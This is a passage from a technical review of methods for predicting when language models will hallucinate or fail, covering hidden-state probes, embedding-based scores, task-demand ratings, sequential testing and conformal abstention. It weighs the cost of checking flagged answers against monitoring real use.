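where m is the midpoint between c and e. A high score means that the question lies towards the "correct" end of the line. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a useful line.

The line performed much better than embeddings on the new factual questions. But on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, its predictions were close to chance for every model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact and reasoning through a problem may rely on different internal signals.

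The method counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it predicts wrong answers in general rather than hallucinations specifically. Abstentions fell at the far "wrong" end of the line. A company that used the score to predict hallucinations might therefore flag many questions that the model would have declined to answer.

### Distance from questions that have answers

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, describes a method that needs no examples of failure. It averages the model's hidden states for questions known to be answerable, then measures the cosine distance from that average to the hidden state of a new prompt. A large distance suggests that the prompt may have no valid answer.

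Du wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" has an answer, while "What is the last Fibonacci number?" does not, because the sequence never ends. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average distance was 0.65 to 0.68 for answerable mathematical prompts and 1.04 to 1.06 for unanswerable ones.

Factual prompts, such as those asking for the capital of France now and in 2050, showed no significant difference. Du argues that an impossible calculation disrupts the structure of a mathematical question, whereas a question about the future or an invented country looks like any other factual question. That is plausible, but there were only ten factual pairs, compared with 50 mathematical ones, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Programming prompts fell in between, with large differences that were statistically significant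 in only one of the three models.

The experiment measured whether a question had an answer, not whether the model hallucinated. Du read the responses of Llama and Qwen to 20 unanswerable mathematical prompts. Each model hallucinated on ten and refused or partly answered the rest. Du acknowledges that the distance may also partly reflect unusual wording.

Even so, the signal caught some failures that repeated runs would miss. Du generated five responses to each prompt and measured how much they disagreed. On the mathematical prompts, disagreement predicted failures with an AUC of only 0.30 to 0.62, because the models often gave the same wrong answer every time.

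### Predicting the failure probability itself

A single response is a poor label for training a risk score. If a prompt fails in 30% of runs, one response marks it as either a complete failure or a complete success. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) generated ten responses to each training question and used the share that were wrong as the label. For a prompt that fails 30% of the time, this estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 46 for a single response.

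They trained a classifier, often called a probe, to predict this share from the hidden states of the prompt. The probe learns which words of the prompt to weight most, instead of weighting them all equally. Training on ten responses matched or beat training on one response in all 15 combinations of model and question set. The AUC rose from 0.732 to 0.780 in one case but didn't change in others.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to predicting the per-prompt failure probability, and it takes little compute to run once trained. But Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for every model and question set, so their main results do not show whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another. The largest model they tested had about 9 billion parameters.

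Hidden states can also give some warning of hallucination in summaries. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) used a small Gemma model's hidden states as it read 1,006 articles to predict whether its summary of each would contain more or less hallucination than the median. The predictions were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Waiting for the answer

A classifier that can also examine the response has more to work with. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HaluNet*, combined three signals from a single response:

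- the probability the model gave to each token it generated
- how widely it spread its probability over alternative tokens
- its hidden states while it generated the answer

The method can't rank prompts before the model runs, but it can stop a risky answer before the user sees it. It doesn't require generating extra responses, and scoring 100 answers added about 0.12 seconds to the generation time.

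Tong and colleagues had three people label 300 answers and excluded 16 ambiguous ones. Among the 20% of answers that HaluNet scored as riskiest, 96.5% were errors (precision). About 47% of all the answers were errors, so the riskiest 20% contained only around 41% of the errors (recall).

The sample was also chosen to have roughly equal numbers of good and bad answers. On SQuAD benchmark questions that came with a source passage, Llama 3 8B hallucinated only 17.1% of the time. The error rate in the riskiest fifth of questions was 2.87 times the average, giving a precision of 49%. For Qwen3 14B, which hallucinated 8.6% of the time, precision was about 25%.

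HaluNet's results on new question sets depended on the model. After training on trivia questions, it transferred reasonably well to SQuAD for Llama but poorly for Qwen.

Access to the answer helps a classifier less if it has only the answer's embedding. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the angles between embeddings can't separate correct answers from answers of the right general kind that are factually wrong. "She was born on 3 July" and "She was born on 15 June" have almost the same embedding, although at most one is true.

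### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks by what they require rather than by their wording. Its method, ADeLe, uses a language model to rate each task on 18 scales that start at 0, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the task is. The method also includes a score for how hard the answer would be to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

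Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is only 2. An ability of 2 means the model succeeds on about half of the tasks at level 2. ADeLe makes its actual predictions with a classifier trained on the ratings and the model's past graded answers, so it works even for models whose internals are private.

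Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They withheld whole tasks from training, and then whole benchmarks, to test how well the predictions generalised. On new benchmarks, ratings lost some accuracy, but a classifier based on word embeddings fell to an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A language model trained on the text of the questions reached 0.69.

ADeLe's predictions worsened more for models trained to reason before answering. On new benchmarks, its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard tasks in their data. Newer models can do even harder tasks, so the scales will need harder examples to remain useful.

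*Nature* has since published the paper, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. Like most of the other methods, ADeLe predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, which differs from predicting hallucination because a model can also fail by abstaining or by making a mistake in its reasoning.

### How much of this is prediction?

The studies used different models, questions and definitions of failure, so the AUCs below are not a ranking of the methods. Comparing the last two columns is more useful.

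| Method | Input | Access to the model | AUC on familiar kinds of prompt | AUC on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassim and colleagues' warning system | Prompt embedding | Graded answers | About 0.82 | Not tested |
| Question embeddings (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | Prompt embedding | Graded answers | 0.76–0.85 | 0.57–0.72 on facts |
| Line between correct and wrong (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | Prompt | Hidden states and graded answers | 0.73–0.83 | 0.59–0.88 on facts; 0.50–0.60 on word problems |
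| Distance from answerable prompts (Du) | Prompt | Hidden states | 0.78–0.84 on maths; 0.77–0.82 on code; 0.66–0.71 on facts | Not tested; each kind had its own reference set |
| Probe (Miftakhova and Zaytsev) | Prompt | Hidden states and graded answers | 0.59–0.86 | Not tested |
| HaluNet | Prompt and answer | Hidden states, token probabilities and graded answers | 0.78–0.89 with a source passage | Uneven |
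| ADeLe | Ratings of the task | Graded answers | 0.84 | 0.81 on new tasks; 0.75 on new benchmarks |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the amount by which a score's AUC exceeds 0.5 roughly measures what the score contributes. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment, the embedding classifiers averaged 0.31 above guessing on trivia and 0.15 on the new factual questions. About half of their advantage therefore depended on the questions being familiar. The line through the hidden states kept about nine tenths of its advantage on the same factual questions, and ADeLe kept nearly three quarters on new benchmarks. These shares are approximate because some question sets may be easier to rank than others.

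In the Harvard study, category alone accounts for about 97% of the combined classifier's advantage over guessing. The remaining 3% could be real information about risk, but showing this would require a test that leaves out entire templates.

Some failures on untested prompts are therefore predictable, and for factual questions the best evidence comes from the model's hidden states. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see these. It can use embeddings or ratings to learn that questions about obscure people's birthdays are risky, but it will find it much harder to predict which birthdays the model will get wrong.

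## What is it worth to predict failures that no test has shown?

The argument for predicting untested failures has four premises:

1. A system will receive prompts that nobody has tested, and it will answer some of them falsely.
2. The risk is much higher on some of these prompts than on others.
3. A method can tell, at least roughly, which prompts are riskier before the system answers them.
4. Acting on the prediction costs less than the harm it prevents.

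The first premise is hard to dispute, since even a long test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the risk. The second holds because real models are more likely to fail on some prompts than on others. The third is partly true, because most predictors work better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones. The fourth depends on prices, so the same predictor could be worth buying for a hospital but not for an app that suggests film titles.

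### Which decisions can a prediction change?

A prediction has practical value only if someone would act differently because of it, for example in deciding whether to release a system. Suppose each answer saves a company $0.50 in staff time and each false answer costs it $10, so releasing the system saves money if the error rate is below 5%. If a forecast of 2% is accurate to within a factor of two, the true rate is between 1% and 4%, and the company can release the system without more testing. If the forecast is 4%, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, so a small trial could prevent an expensive mistake.

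The company can also use a prediction to decide where to test further, which requires only a ranking of prompts. With Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking, finding each prompt with hidden failures took about 60% fewer runs, although those failures were unsafe responses, not factual errors.

The third decision is how to handle each prompt in use. Cassim and colleagues propose answering low-risk prompts as usual, adding a document search or more cautious instructions for medium-risk ones, and sending the riskiest to a person or refusing them. When their warning system flagged 30% of prompts, about five in six of the flagged responses were acceptable, so refusing all the flagged prompts would withhold about five good answers for every false one. That makes sense only if a false answer does more than five times as much harm as a good answer does good.

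An early prediction can also save the cost of generating an answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used models' hidden states to predict success on mathematics and programming problems before the models answered, then used the predictions to choose a model for each problem. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost. But the predictions became less reliable when a model reasoned for longer. As one model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, the predictions' AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

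### How much is a warning worth?

Let c be the cost of checking an answer and L the cost of an error that reaches the user. If a check always fixes the error, checking is worth doing when the probability of an error exceeds c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this rule to AI answers. An answer with a 30% chance of an error should go to a reviewer if the review costs 20% of L, but not if it costs 40%.

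Cassim and colleagues' results can illustrate the calculation, although they come from artificial prompts and are not a forecast for any real product. At a hallucination rate of 5.6%, 56,000 of 1 million prompts would produce a hallucination. The table compares three ways to choose 300,000 of the 1 million prompts to check.

| Choice of prompts | Errors caught | Checking pays when an error costs more than |
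|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the warning system | 49,700 | 6c |
| Flagged, with half the catch rate | 24,800 | 12c |
| Random | 16,800 | 18c |

The second row allows for distribution shift, which could make the warning system much less accurate on real customers' prompts.

A company could also check every prompt. The 700,000 unflagged prompts contain the other 6,300 errors, so checking them too pays only when an error costs more than about 111c. Checking only the flagged prompts is therefore best when an error costs between 6c and 111c. Checking nothing is best below that range, and checking everything is best above it. If the catch rate halves, the range shrinks to between 12c and 22c. If the flags are random, both limits are 18c and the range disappears.

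If each check costs $1, the total cost of checks and remaining errors per million prompts is:

| Cost of one error | No checks | Flagged only | Flagged only, half the catch rate | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $168,000 | $319,000 | $393,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $20 | $1,120,000 | $427,000 | $923,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $200 | $11,200,000 | $1,566,000 | $6,533,000 | $1,000,000 |

The prediction is worth the money it saves compared with the best policy that doesn't use it. When an error costs $20, the warning system saves $573,000 per million prompts, or $77,000 if its catch rate halves. The system saves nothing when an error costs $3 or $200.

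Medical researchers evaluate diagnostic tests in a similar way. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. The alternatives include treating every patient and treating none.

In some businesses, errors cost too little for such a warning to save money. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They estimated the cost of a review from the reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers it would drive away. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so reviewing a decision would save money only if the decision had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Among the prompts that Cassim and colleagues' system flagged,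 the chance of an error was 16.6%.

Prediction also adds little when the remedy is cheap. Suppose a web search costs one cent and halves the chance of a false answer. Searching on flagged prompts saves money once an error costs more than about 12 cents, and searching on all the others saves money once an error costs more than about $2.21. A company whose errors cost $20 would therefore save money by searching every time. The predictor would be more useful to it for rationing something expensive, such as an expert's time.

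### What if the checks are imperfect?

Reviewers miss some errors and occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this in the rule. With e for the share of answers that are still wrong after review, a check pays when

probability of an error > e + c/L

If 5% of flagged answers are still wrong after review, checking them is worthwhile when an error costs more than about 8.6c, up from 6c with perfect review. Imperfect review has a greater effect on unflagged answers, because only 0.9% of them are false to begin with. If 1% are false after careless review, checking makes the answers slightly worse and isn't worthwhile however much an error costs.

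When reviewers can check only a few answers, the riskiest may not be the best ones to choose. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, give each answer a priority of

risk × ease of repair × impact / cost of the check

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. Reviewers could check 144 of the answers. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by priority each selected about 140 wrong answers, but the evidence could directly correct about 43 of those selected by risk and about 102 of those selected by priority.

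The gain came largely from choosing wrong numbers for review, which are easy to correct from a table. Claims that exaggerated the scope of a finding never reached the reviewers in one run, and the errors left unreviewed were more severe overall. Park and colleagues also set the scores for ease and impact themselves instead of measuring them with real reviewers. A hospital that can withhold a dangerous answer should give less weight to how easily someone could correct it.

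### Can a system limit its error rate as it answers?

Another approach is to measure the risk of a prompt when it arrives. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, sets a limit on the failure probability and tests each prompt against it:

1. Generate a response to the prompt, and have an automatic detector label it as a hallucination or not.
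2. Calculate the share of responses so far that are hallucinations, and a margin of error around it.
3. If the share plus the margin is within the limit, generate one more response and send it to the user.
4. If the share minus the margin is above the limit, abstain.
5. Otherwise, generate another response and repeat. Abstain if the maximum number of responses is not enough to decide.

After n responses, the margin is

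√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)]

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong decision, such as 5%. Mohandas designed the margin to allow for looking at the results after every response, which would make an ordinary margin of error too narrow. The stated guarantee is that, with at least 95% confidence, a prompt that passes has a failure probability within the limit.

Unlike the predictors, this method measures the actual prompt and needs no similar examples, but it requires many responses. Mohandas tested it on Llama 3.3 70B with a limit of 40% and at most 40 responses per question. All the easy questions and half the medium ones passed, and the system abstained on all the hard ones, such as questions about future events. A limit of 40% is far too loose for most products. With a limit of 5%, the formula requires about 1,200 responses without a hallucination before the user gets an answer.

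By the rule of three, a single test of about 60 clean responses would support the same 5% limit. Most of the difference arises because the formula's margin suits failure rates near 50% and is much too wide for rare failures. The reported results also don't match the formula. It requires at least 17 clean responses to pass a question at the 40% limit, but the easy questions passed after an average of 9.3.

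Even 60 responses would be expensive. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) notes that a check by a language model can cost about as much as generating the answer. Generating and checking 60 responses would then cost about 120 times as much as one unchecked answer. A company might accept that cost for a question that thousands of customers ask, but it could instead have a person write the answer once and store it.

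The guarantee also depends on the detector. If it misses half of all hallucinations, a prompt that passes at 5% could fail 10% of the time. Checking more responses would not help if the detector accepts the same false date every time. Mohandas acknowledges that automatic detectors may be unreliable on open-ended questions. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) addresses this by limiting the detector's error rate. It uses human-labeled answers to set an uncertainty threshold, and the detector returns a result only when its uncertainty is below that threshold.

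A cheaper approach, called conformal risk control, generates one answer and withholds it if its confidence score is too low. The developer sets the cut-off using labelled examples, so that the answers above it meet a target error rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that reducing an error rate μ to a target α by withholding answers requires abstaining on at least

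(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of prompts. Going from 5.6% to 1% means abstaining on at least 4.6%, even with a score that identifies every error perfectly. Cassim and colleagues' system would have to abstain on about 30% to reach 0.9%.

These cut-offs also depend on new data resembling the data used to set them. Kotte set them on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The answers' error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A version that received the correct result after every response approved none of the 16, which was the safe outcome, but a deployed system rarely gets that much feedback.

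### Is it cheaper to monitor real use?

Grading 2,000 random responses after release costs 2,000c, less than 1% of the cost of checking 300,000 flagged prompts. It also measures the error rate on the mix of prompts users actually send, without a forecast. If false answers do little damage and the company can correct them quickly, this monitoring is the better choice.

But monitoring finds errors only after users have received them. Suppose a system answers 1 million prompts a day and gives a false answer about a drug interaction to 1 in 5,000 of them. A random daily sample of 2,000 answers has a 33% chance of including at least one of these, so finding the first would take about three days on average. By then, about 600 users would have received the false answer. If the average harm per user were $20, the total would be $12,000 and prediction might not be worth the effort, but if it were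 $20,000, the total would be $12 million.

Monitoring is also harder than this example suggests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It cites research finding that correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys or respond only when they are unhappy. A company that relies on complaints will mainly learn of errors that users recognise, as Air Canada did when a customer pursued a refund.

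Monitoring and prediction can also support each other. Graded responses from real use are good training data for a predictor, and the company can use the predictor to help choose which other responses to grade. The company still needs to grade a random sample, because grading only the responses that the predictor rates as high-risk would not reveal the failures that the predictor misses.

### Why not just fix the failures?

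A company that can predict a failure may be able to remove its cause, for example by correcting the model's instructions or documents. The warning system costs $300,000 per million prompts at $1 a check, so a $100,000 repair that made the system unnecessary would pay for itself after about 333,000 prompts.

Cassim and colleagues' data support this objection. Switching from GPT-4o-mini, the worst of their ten models, to Claude Haiku 4.5, the best, would have cut hallucinations by about 92%. That is slightly more than the 89% the warning system could catch, and switching requires no checks.

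Failures are harder to fix when they have no single cause. A company may know that its model is unreliable on the birthdays of obscure people but be unable to correct thousands of separate facts. If the company rents the model, it can't retrain it freely, and the supplier's next version may be months away. Until the failures are fixed, the company can use predictions to send risky questions to a search engine or a person.

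### Do predictors fail on the prompts where they are needed?

Predictors tend to do worst on new kinds of prompt, which are also the kinds a company has the least evidence about. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* for a related problem, choosing which of several models should answer a prompt. They withheld one type of task at a time and chose a model for its prompts based on how each model had performed on the 100 most similar prompts from the other types. The table shows the average score, which rewards accuracy and penalizes cost.

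| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Similar prompts, by embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Similar prompts, by hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

Choosing a model for each prompt with embeddings gave no advantage over using one model for everything. Most of a new prompt's neighbours came from one other type of task with a similar topic or format, and that type was rarely the best predictor of which model would do well.

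Hidden states worked better, and Torti and colleagues took them from one small open model rather than from the models they were choosing between. A company that can't access a rented model's hidden states could therefore use the same technique. But choosing between models is a different problem from predicting whether one of them will hallucinate, and nobody has shown that the technique works for the second problem.

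A weaker predictor can still be useful. If it flags 30% of prompts, it does better than chance if it catches more than 30% of the errors. The objection succeeds if the catch rate on new prompts falls to about 30%, or if it falls far enough that checking everything becomes cheaper, which happens at about 37.5% when an error costs 20c.

### Does a low score create false confidence?

A low risk score can do harm if people treat it as proof that an answer is correct. Suppose users notice 80% of false answers when they know any answer may be wrong, but none of those a system has marked as low-risk. Without the system, users would miss 11,200 of the 56,000 errors. With it, they would miss the 6,300 errors it fails to flag, which is still an improvement. But if the system flagged only half as many errors, users would miss 31,200, nearly three times as many as without it.

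A score may miss the most convincing errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways to choose 20% of a model's answers to financial questions for human review. Methods based on the model's output caught only 7% to 25% of the confident wrong answers, while choosing at random would catch about 20%. Classifiers that used the model's internal states still caught only 26% to 40%.

A company can reduce this danger by not telling users that an answer is low-risk and by regularly checking a random sample of unflagged answers. In a sample of 1,000, it should find about nine false answers if the warning system works as well as it did in the original test, and about 45 if the catch rate has halved. If the company can't run these checks, or if its staff would stop reading unflagged answers carefully, it may be safer not to use the scores.
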